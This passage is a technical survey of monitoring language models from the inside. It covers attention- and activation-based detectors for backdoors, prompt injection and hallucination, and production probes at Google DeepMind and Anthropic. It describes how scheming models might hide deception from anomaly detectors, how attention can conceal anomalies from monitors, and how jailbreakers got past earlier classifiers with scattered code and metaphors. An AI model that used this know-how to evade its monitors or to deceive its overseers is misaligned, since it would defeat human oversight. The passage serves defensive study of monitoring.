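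A later proposal is to delete some of the AI's planned actions and check whether the model then predicts contradictory images. If it does, the plan probably involves tampering, because half-finished tampering looks incoherent. For example, if an AI plans to tamper with two cameras and we delete half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond and the other may not. If we delete half of an honest guard's actions, the thief may succeed, but all cameras will show an empty vault.

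Matolcsi considers this clever but doubts that it solves the problem. Nobody has shown how to delete parts of a plan in a principled way, and there are exponentially many subsets to try, although a good search might avoid testing them all. An AI could also hire people to tamper with the cameras, and deleting part of that plan may not produce a contradiction. If the thief tampers with the cameras and an honest AI protects each one separately, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves half the cameras exposed, so the images contradict each other and the honest AI looks guilty.

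### From planted triggers to unplanned anomalies

Most of this evidence comes from anomalies that researchers planted. ARC recommended backdoors as a test because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms and make it easy to check whether a detector works. Any general method should be able to detect backdoors, so a failure is strong evidence against a method. Llama's results on city populations are such a failure.

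A successful detection is harder to interpret, because planted anomalies have properties that make them easier to find. Researchers add them in a separate round of training, give them a definite trigger and produce many examples of the same behaviour. Keenan and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on the separate training, since it assumes that the backdoor uses weights that contribute little to normal behaviour. This assumption may not hold for a harmful behaviour that develops from a model's ordinary abilities.

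Deception is the most important example. ARC imagines a model whose goal is to produce paperclips. It predicts videos accurately in training because it expects this to help it survive, but once deployed, it gives false predictions that serve its goal. ARC acknowledges that both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but hopes that they still have different causes, because predictions vary with what the model believes in training and with what it wants people to think in deployment.

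Matolcsi is sceptical of this too. A scheming model may betray its developers for the same reason it usually helps them, which is that the action serves its long-term goal at the time. Judged by its reason, the betrayal would not be anomalous. The model may also have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training. The trusted data would then already contain the anomaly, and the detector would learn to treat it as normal.

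ARC proposed tests that lie between backdoors and deception, in which an ordinary model produces the same output by two mechanisms, both learned in normal training and neither set off by an artificial trigger. For example, a model may write a wrong answer for a character in a story because the model lacks the right one, or because it represents the character as not knowing it. Given many examples of the first kind, a detector should flag the second. Neither Johnston and colleagues nor Keenan and colleagues ran such a test on a language model, so their results don't show how well these detectors separate mechanisms that nobody planted.

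## How attention hides anomalies from feature monitors

Most monitors check one activation vector at a time, but an attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from several tokens. An anomaly can therefore lie in the relation between two tokens even if neither token's vector is unusual.

### Reading the wrong token

Suppose a model receives a user instruction and a quoted document. For simplicity, assume the network represents the instruction as (1, 0) and the document as (0, 1), and that an attention head at the last token copies what it reads unchanged.

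| Case | Weight on the instruction | Weight on the document | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a summary and gets one | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| User asks the model to carry out the steps in the document, and it does | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) |
| User asks for a summary, but the model obeys the document | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) |

The last row is a successful prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that an attacker hid in a document. If the trusted data contains the first two cases, a detector has already seen every vector in the injection. The injection only combines them in a new way, with the head attending mostly to the document although the user asked for a summary.

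This hides the anomaly only if no single vector contains both facts. Suppose the last token's vector has a third entry that is 1 if the user wants a summary and 0 otherwise. The normal cases are then (0.9, 0.1, 1) and (0.1, 0.9, 0), while the injection gives (0.1, 0.9, 1). A Mahalanobis detector could flag the injection, because the first and third entries always rise and fall together in the trusted data.

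*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says red. The researchers found two groups of attention heads that check the match directly, though they had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question. Concordance heads read the "banana" token when the colour fits, and discordance heads read it when it doesn't.

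The vector at "banana" is the same in both prompts, because a token can't attend to later tokens, but different heads attend to it in each prompt. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also helped distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

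In this example, the discordance heads write features for discordant statements into the stream, and a monitor in a later layer could read them along a single direction. But a monitor at the "banana" token would detect nothing unusual at any layer.

### Features that change direction on the way

A head also transforms what it moves. If a feature has direction w and strength s at token j, its contribution to the stream at token i is

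> aᵢⱼ · s · O V w

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and the matrix product O V is the head's value-output matrix. Suppose w = (1, 0), s = 1, the weight is 0.9, and the matrix turns vectors by 90 degrees. The feature then arrives as (0, 0.9). A monitor along w reads 1 at the source and 0 at the destination, although the head has moved nearly all of the feature. If the matrix turned w by only 60 degrees, the reading would be 0.45, just below a threshold of 0.5.

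It is useful to the model for attention heads to turn one feature into another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that heads at the first "Sally" attend to the previous token and turn that token's "Aunt" feature into a feature for "the last token was Aunt". If the feature arrived unchanged, the model couldn't distinguish the word "Aunt" from a name that follows it. Another group of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large" when the model has to give the opposite of the French word "petit".

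Many features barely pass through an attention head. In LLaMA-2-7B, a head's value vectors have 128 entries, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream, so the head can pass on at most 128 independent directions. If the value matrix preserved lengths within those directions, a random direction in the residual stream would keep about 3% of its squared length. Training presumably devotes the 128 directions to information that is useful to move between positions, which may not include the monitored feature.

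A monitor's builder can calculate O V w for a given head and monitor that direction as well. A probe trained on activations at the destination will find the new direction without calculating O V w. Both approaches depend on the same heads moving the feature in every context. If one head moves it in emails and another in card games, it can arrive along two different directions, so that it is no longer represented in parallel as it was at the source.

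The attention weight alone doesn't show how much a head moves from a token. A weight of 0.6 on a token whose value vector has length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes 0.5.

### Pairs of features

No linear monitor can do what the concordance heads do, even if it reads both tokens. A linear monitor gives each token a score, adds the scores, and compares the sum to a threshold T. To accept yellow bananas and red cherries, the scores for "banana" and "yellow" must add up to more than T, and so must those for "cherry" and "red". The four scores then total more than 2T. But to reject red bananas and yellow cherries, the same four scores must total less than 2T, which is a contradiction.

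An attention head can check the match because it multiplies. If the vectors at both tokens are sums of features, the score that token i gives to token j before softmax is

> score = sum over all pairs a, b of fₐ g_b ( Q wₐ · K w_b ) / √d

where fₐ is the strength of feature a at token i, and g_b is the strength of feature b at token j. Suppose only one pair matters to a head, and it adds 4 to the score when both features are present. With one competing token at a score of 0, the weight on token j is 98% if both are present and 50% otherwise. Each feature may be common in trusted data, so alarms on the two features separately would miss the new combination or go off constantly.

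Checking every pair of SAE latents isn't feasible. If 100 latents are active at each token, two tokens form 10,000 pairs of latents. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of tokens, which makes about 5 billion pairs of latents.

Kamath and colleagues therefore list only the largest terms for the heads that matter to a particular output. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term came from a feature on "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed this feature from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, partly because other heads seemed to compensate. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads.

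Several feature pairs can contribute independently to one attention score. With "Aunt Mary Sue", one contribution came from "Mary" at the reading token and "follows Mary" at the token read, and another came from the aunt-or-uncle feature at both. The list of pairs doesn't fully explain an attention pattern, because softmax makes the attention to each token depend on the scores of the others. A head may read one token because something lowered the score of another, and the researchers still have to find such effects by hand.

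### Finding the directions that a head uses

The weights of a head offer a shorter list of candidates than an SAE does. Singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix QᵀK as a set of paired directions, uₖ on the query side and vₖ on the key side, each with a gain σₖ. Leaving out the division by √d, the score becomes

> score = sum over k of ( xᵢ · uₖ ) σₖ ( vₖ · xⱼ )

A head with 64 query entries has at most 64 such pairs, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have at most 9,216 in total. That would be few enough to monitor if the pairs matched the model's features.

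Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give reasons to expect that singular vectors often align with features. They trained a small model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and a head that had to attend whenever one feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the head's top pair of singular vectors pointed along these two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all the relevant features aligned with singular vectors and became orthogonal to the other features, which would reduce interference for a monitor.

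Their theorem covers one pair of features. It says that the trained head's singular vectors are proportional to

> Σ_X⁻¹ x and Σ_Y⁻¹ y

where x and y are the two features' directions, and Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how all the features in the query and key tokens spread over the space. If they spread evenly, the singular vectors match the features exactly. Features in real models don't spread evenly, but in a small model with a similar degree of unevenness to GPT-2's, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

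Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. If the alignment holds, a few singular pairs should account for most of a head's preference for a token. In GPT-2, the number needed varied between the heads studied but was usually small. In Pythia-160M, one to four pairs were typically enough. The effect in Pythia disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the gains, so it doesn't come from a few large gains. They chose heads that earlier work had shown to help complete sentences about two named people. Other heads may use more features at once.

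*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses singular vectors to trace why a head attended to a token in a particular prompt. The method splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto the head's singular vectors. It then removes the most influential pieces one by one until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed pieces, called signals, caused the attention in the sense that the head wouldn't have attended to the token without them.

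A language model described each signal, and the signal counted as interpretable if the description fitted its strongest examples better than random ones. 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This test is easy to pass, so these percentages don't show that the descriptions were precise enough for alarms.

Given the same name-completion task in four languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but the signals that caused the heads to attend were often specific to a language. Circuits tended to be more similar for closely related languages. A monitor that recorded only which heads were active could miss the language-specific signals, and one designed to detect the English signal could miss the corresponding signal in another language.

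### Jobs shared between heads

Several attention heads may also perform one function together, so that examining any single head does not reveal it. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share dimensions.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for features spread across attention heads in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for one attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could move between tokens using any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

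Jobs may also extend across layers. A dictionary trained on the values of heads in layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. The researchers consider all of this preliminary. Also, a replacement that works better with mixtures of heads is only indirect evidence that the original model organises its heads that way.

If an anomaly is spread across many attention heads, checking heads one at a time loses sensitivity. Suppose an anomaly raises the attention of 16 heads by one standard deviation each. An alarm set at three standard deviations on each head will usually miss it. If the heads' normal fluctuations are independent, the sum of the 16 rises by four of its own standard deviations, which is easy to detect. But the monitor's builder has to know which heads to add. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces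 an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, which may help describe individual heads but doesn't by itself reveal such groups.

### Attention sinks

Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, even if no token is relevant to the head's function. In many language models, heads then put most of their weight on the first token or a punctuation mark, regardless of its meaning. These tokens are called attention sinks. Their value vectors are usually small, so a head that attends mostly to a sink adds little to the residual stream.

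In the middle layers, the residual stream at a sink often has a few entries that are thousands of times larger than typical ones. These entries can make a distance score miss anomalies at other tokens. Suppose an entry has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at ordinary tokens but equals 1,000 at the first token, and every text has 100 tokens. Over all tokens, its average is 10 and its standard deviation is about 99.5. An anomaly that shifts this entry by 20 at an ordinary token is a shift of 20 standard deviations if the monitor uses only ordinary tokens to compute the standard deviation, but only about 0.2 if it uses all tokens.

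The opposite error occurs if the builder excludes sinks when fitting the detector but not when running it. Any harmless sink then lies 1,000 standard deviations from the average, and the detector flags it. Cosines also become misleading, because two vectors of 4,096 entries that share an entry of 1,000 have a cosine of about 0.996 even if their other entries, each about 1 in size, are unrelated.

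The simplest correction is to exclude the first token, and any other token whose vector is extremely long, when fitting and scoring the monitor. To detect anomalies at the sinks too, a builder can fit a separate average and covariance for them. Measuring scale with medians also helps, because a median hardly moves when 1% of the values are huge.

Sinks also affect detectors that read attention. Suppose a head puts 0.90 of its weight on a sink, 0.08 on the user's instruction and 0.02 on a document, and an injection swaps the last two weights. The weight on the instruction falls by 0.06, but its share of the weight outside the sink falls from 80% to 20%. The detector's builder must know where the sink is to exclude it. If the sink were counted as part of the instruction, the instruction's share would fall only from 98% to 92%.

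### Attention as a sign of backdoors

Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models, a well-known use of attention patterns, searches a model for hidden triggers before deployment and doesn't monitor individual requests. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a trigger produces a "double triangle" in the attention pattern. A map of a prompt's attention weights normally fills one triangle, since tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. If the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the other tokens attend little to them, the map splits into two smaller triangles.

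The Hacker News (2026) reports two further signs. The trigger makes the model's output much less random, and backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. The scanner uses this leakage first. According to AI News, prompting a model with only its chat-format markers often makes it reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then checks the attention patterns that candidate triggers produce.

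The attention check is therefore useful only if the trigger leaks. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for leaks in a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a specific prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This trigger is a style of talking about a subject, which is harder to memorise than a fixed phrase and so less likely to leak.

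Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, instead monitor prompts as they arrive. They fitted several detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and autoencoder reconstruction error, to normal attention patterns and activations in backdoored Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The ensemble detected harmful cases with 96% accuracy, but because it uses both attention and activations, this result doesn't show how much the attention patterns contributed.

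Monitoring activations may be enough to detect fixed triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained SAEs on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The SAE latents separated triggered prompts from controls with a nearly perfect F1 score. In Keenan and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance on activations also worked well for simple triggers.

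Activation monitors can do worse if they look for harmful requests in general. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request moves its activations close to those of harmless requests. A harmfulness monitor could then mistake the request for a harmless one, as the model does. Attention might still show that the trigger caused the shift, but none of these studies compares attention and activation detectors on the same triggered requests.

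### Attention as a sign of injected instructions

Prompt injection is a more natural application, because it consists of reading an instruction from the wrong source. *Attention Tracker* (2024) uses what it calls the distraction effect: in some heads, attention at the last token moves from the original instruction to the injected one. For each head, the detector computes a focus score, which in its public code is

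> focus = (attention to the instruction) / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

To find suitable heads, the researchers used 30 generated sentences, each with and without a simple command to ignore the earlier instruction. They kept a head only if its average focus on normal text, minus k standard deviations, was higher than its average focus under attack, plus k standard deviations. The detector averages the focus scores of the selected heads and flags the prompt if the average is low. In the sink example above, the focus is 0.8 for the normal prompt and 0.2 for the attack.

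The heads chosen this way don't work everywhere. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on five models, including on tasks where an AI agent reads long outputs from tools. They also tried a version that uses the focus score of every head and gives each head the weight

> w = (average focus under attack − average normal focus) / (variance under attack + normal variance)

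This formula leaves out a small constant that keeps the weights from becoming too large. Kawasaki and Lee compared both methods with a logistic regression on activations from the last layer. The table gives average AUROCs. The first column uses the original 30 sentences to choose the heads, and the other columns use training data from the same dataset as the test.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, original heads | Attention Tracker, heads chosen again | Weighted heads | Activations |
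|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Attention Tracker fails on AgentDojo even after its heads are reselected, because it keeps only heads whose focus on the instruction falls during an attack. In Qwen2 1.5B, focus rose in 41.7% of heads, and these heads accounted for 27.1% of the squared weight in the new version. On the other datasets, such heads accounted for at most 3.6%.

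The head weights form a vector, and its direction differs across these datasets. The weights learned on AgentDojo had a cosine of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those learned elsewhere. Resampling the AgentDojo training data gave weights with an average cosine of 0.80, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. However, the AgentDojo data had only 51 examples in total, so its exact figures are unreliable.

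Activations did about as well as attention when the training and test data came from the same source. When the data came from different datasets, the average AUROC was 0.79 for weighted heads, 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for activations. This suggests that attention transfers better, but the comparison puts activations at a disadvantage because it uses the last layer, and probes usually work better on middle layers. An activation classifier also has thousands of weights to fit, while the attention detector has a few hundred, which matters with so few examples. Kawasaki and Lee found a similar effect within the attention data. Modelling correlations between heads as well improved results on familiar data but lowered the average across datasets from 0.85 to 0.70 in the one model they tested.

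With standard software, the attention detectors raised peak memory at 2,048 tokens from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 for the activation classifier. They need only the last token's attention, so a better implementation could avoid most of this increase.

Averaging or weighting the heads' focus scores still discards information about how attention is distributed within the instruction and the data. *AlignSentinel* (2026) instead trains a classifier on the full attention maps. The classifier distinguishes data without instructions, data with harmless instructions (such as an email that says "please reply by Friday") and data whose instructions conflict with the user's or developer's. Training on these three categories also made it better at recognising attacks than training it only to distinguish attacks from everything else.

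### Attacks that work and attacks that fail

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested whether detectors detect the presence of an injection or its success. They gave two open models 2,000 injected prompts each, had a language model judge whether each attack succeeded, and compared the successful and failed attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. All the detectors in the table except Attention Tracker read activations. PIShield is a linear probe at the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean from injected prompts. The exposure probe detects that an agent has encountered an injection, and the role probe measures whether the untrusted text looks like a system message inside the model. J-lens translates activations into words the model is disposed to say, and a probe then checks for words about attacks.

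| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks on both models, and PIShield was best at detecting failed ones. A plausible explanation is that an obvious attack leaves a strong trace in the activations, which helps both the probe and the model detect it. But to follow an injected instruction, the model has to use information from the untrusted text, and attention measures this more directly.

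Successful and failed attacks also differed in their wording. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, which added a statement that the embedded instruction was authoritative. These stronger versions make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a detector may have partly responded to the added statement. But they make up only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, where Attention Tracker's advantage was just as large.

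None of the probes in this comparison were trained to predict attack success, so the comparison doesn't show that activations lack information about it. Gupta and Tembey cite earlier work on Qwen3-8B in which activation probes trained on attack success reached AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891. In another study they cite, a probe for the presence of an injection separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.707, while probes trained on success averaged 0.953. A detector's training target may therefore matter as much as whether it reads attention or activations. All of Gupta and Tembey's prompts explicitly marked the boundary between the task and the external content. Without such a marker, someone building a detector may not know which tokens to count as the instruction.

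### Attention as a sign of hallucination

A model that summarises a document should keep reading the document as it writes. Lookback Lens, an early detector, checks this with a ratio for each head:

> lookback ratio = (attention to the context) / (attention to the context + attention to the model's own response)

If a head gives the document a weight of 0.6 and the response 0.2, its ratio is 0.75. If the weights change to 0.1 and 0.7, the ratio falls to about 0.13, which may mean that the model is continuing its own text without using the document. A logistic regression combines the ratios of all heads. The method suits errors about a document in the prompt, but not questions the model answers from memory, because they come with no document to compare against.

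Simpler summaries of attention can lose the information needed to detect an anomaly. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes with attention entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread. Entropy doesn't depend on which token gets which weight. A head that switches from weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33 before and after, so an entropy detector would miss the injection in the first example of this section. The study also averages entropy over heads, which can cancel opposite changes in different heads.

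More flexible detectors track which tokens attend to which. One of them, CHARM, turns each prompt and response into a graph, as ffabffrasca explains in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*. Each token is a node, and two tokens are connected if the attention between them exceeds a threshold. CHARM can also attach each token's activations to its node. A neural network then passes information along the connections and marks the parts of the response it classifies as hallucinated. CHARM's developers report that it clearly outperforms detectors that use only attention or only activations.

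They also built ACT-ViT, which reads activations from all tokens and layers but not attention. It outperforms probes that read a single vector, even on a new model, once its developers have fitted a linear adapter to that model. Some of CHARM's advantage over simple probes may therefore come from reading many tokens with a more powerful network rather than from attention.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) argues that activation probes tend to learn task-specific correlations rather than a general signal of confidence. This fits Kawasaki and Lee's tests, in which activations transferred poorly. But their head weights also differed between agent tasks and other data, so attention signals can be task-specific too.

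### Does attention add information?

The model calculates each attention pattern from the vectors that enter the layer, so anyone who has all of those vectors and the model's weights can, in principle, calculate it too. But a monitor that reads one vector lacks the other tokens' vectors, and a linear monitor that reads several still can't compute the products that determine where a head attends. Attention patterns therefore give these monitors information they wouldn't otherwise have.

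Later activation vectors often contain the result of attention, as with the features for discordant statements in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This probably explains why activation probes can do well at detecting injections and backdoors. However, the result may enter the residual stream in a direction the monitor doesn't read, or it may look the same as a result with a harmless cause. Monitoring attention weights can also miss anomalies, because the weights show where a head reads but not what information it moves. For example, if a head normally reads a document to find facts for a summary, an injection could make it collect instructions there instead without changing its attention weights.

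In experiments so far, the advantages of using attention are mainly practical. It reduces thousands of activation entries to a few hundred numbers about sources, which helps when labelled examples are scarce and the builder knows which text to trust. On one quirky-model task, Johnston and colleagues used per-head effects to detect an anomaly that activation detectors missed, but adding these effects didn't improve average performance across tasks.

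None of these studies shows that an attention monitor outperforms an activation monitor trained to predict the same outcome from several tokens at a well-chosen layer. A fair test would train both monitors on the same successful and failed injections, then test each alone and both together on agent tasks from a source not used in training.

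## Probes on production traffic

The tests described so far mostly used datasets built for research. A monitor on a commercial model has to handle whatever users send, and it must raise few false alarms because they annoy customers. In January 2026, two developers published detailed accounts of probes built for such monitoring. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers requests for help with cyberattacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

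### From token scores to one verdict

A probe gives each token a score, and a long prompt can have a million tokens. Combining the scores into one decision is called pooling, and the simplest method is to take their mean. Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens that each score 1, and the user pastes it into a document whose other 9,990 tokens score 0. The mean falls from 1 to 0.001, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch the request alone but miss it in the document.

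Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a single harmless token can then trigger a false alarm, and the risk grows with the length of the prompt. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens almost always causes a false alarm.

Other rules lie between these two. A moving average updates a running value m at each token j with score sⱼ, and the verdict uses the highest value it reaches:

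> mⱼ = 0.5 sⱼ + 0.5 mⱼ₋₁

An attention-weighted mean lets the probe learn which tokens matter:

> score = ( sum over j of exp(q · yⱼ) sⱼ ) / ( sum over j of exp(q · yⱼ) )

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j, usually after some processing, and q is a learned vector. The table compares the rules on 10,000 tokens. The attention-weighted mean is calculated on the assumption that q · yⱼ is 5 for tokens that score 1 and 0 for all others, so each high-scoring token counts about 148 times as much as any other token.

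| Pooling rule | Ten harmful tokens in a row | One stray token in a harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Highest moving average | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Highest mean over ten neighbouring tokens | 1 | 0.1 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The attention-weighted mean delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. The ten harmful tokens would give a mean of 0.60 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.0015 in a text of a million.

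All these rules use the same probe weights at every token, so they can only work if the concept is parallel across positions. A harmful request must shift the activations in much the same way at token 50 as at token 500,000.

### The Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt, and they don't check the model's answers. Every probe except the linear baselines first passes the activations through a small neural network. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The long test prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

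The developers chose each threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted error. The weights were 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The table gives error rates on test data. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rewritten attacks by hiding each harmful request in a story.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed rewritten attacks |
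|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
| Highest attention-weighted mean over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
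| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The two linear rows use the same training method and differ only in pooling. Changing the pooling rule cut missed long attacks from 99% to under 2% but caused more false alarms, so the direction learned from short prompts still carried a signal in very long ones. This is partly unsurprising, because some test prompts began with the harmful request, and since a token can't attend to later tokens, the activations there are the same as in a short prompt. Other prompts placed the request at the end or just before the last repository, after the model had already read a great deal of code.

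Pooling didn't make probing reliable on multi-turn conversations. The linear probe with the moving average flagged about 95% of multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Because the training data had so few multi-turn examples, we can't tell whether the direction representing the concept changes during a conversation, as it seemed to for factuality in Gemma, or whether the probe never learned to separate attacks from harmless conversations.

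The developers selected the probe in the second-to-last row for further experiments. It handled long prompts about as well as the probe trained on them, without the 22-fold increase in training cost. The linear baselines may look worse than they should. On other classification tasks, the developers' linear probes did much worse than ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. The developers attribute this gap to training settings tuned for larger probes.

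The selected probe had a higher overall weighted error than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash when a missed attack had a weight of 5 (2.64% versus 2.04%), but a lower one when the weight was 1 (0.88% versus 1.32%). The developers started with a weight of 1 and raised it because the lower weight led to too many misses.

The probe's main advantage is its price, which is more than 10,000 times lower than Flash's. This makes it suitable as the first stage of a cascade, in which a cheap check settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to an expensive check:

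> probe score ≤ τ₁: treat as harmless
>
> τ₁ < probe score < τ₂: ask Gemini 2.5 Flash
>
> probe score ≥ τ₂: treat as harmful

A cascade of this kind had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. It can be more accurate than either the probe or Flash alone because Flash misclassifies some prompts that the probe classifies confidently and correctly. At the setting with the lowest error, the cascade passed 8% of prompts to Flash according to one part of the paper and about 3% according to another. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

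Attackers can still get past the defence by adapting to it. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 21%. The developers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

All these figures come from test sets. Google DeepMind says the findings informed probes it has deployed in Gemini for real users, but it doesn't publish their detection or false positive rates on live traffic.

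### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two separate language models, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the answer as it appeared. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Some attackers got around it by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and telling the model to put it back together. Others had the model write in metaphors that looked harmless to the answer classifier, which couldn't see the prompt.

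The researchers first replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This made jailbreaks harder to find but took 50% more compute, so they looked for a first stage that needed less and eventually used a linear probe. It reads all layers of the protected model and scores the exchange at every token while the model writes.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while most of a harmful exchange may be innocent. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and then weight each position's loss by

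> wₜ = exp(zₜ) / ( sum over all positions u of exp(zᵤ) )

where zₜ is the averaged score at position t, before conversion to a probability. Suppose a harmful exchange has three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 4. The last one gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the probe pays almost nothing for rating the innocent opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the same weighting punishes the 4 severely, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

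In use, the probe keeps a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, checks the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, rather than letting the classifier overrule the probe, because the two make partly different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (paid attempts to break the system), combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe alone almost matched the classifier on these exchanges but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

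The probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running a separate model with 4 billion parameters. In earlier work, Anthropic found in 2025 that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports results comparable to those of medium-sized language models with a million times less computation.

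From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the new system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

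| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
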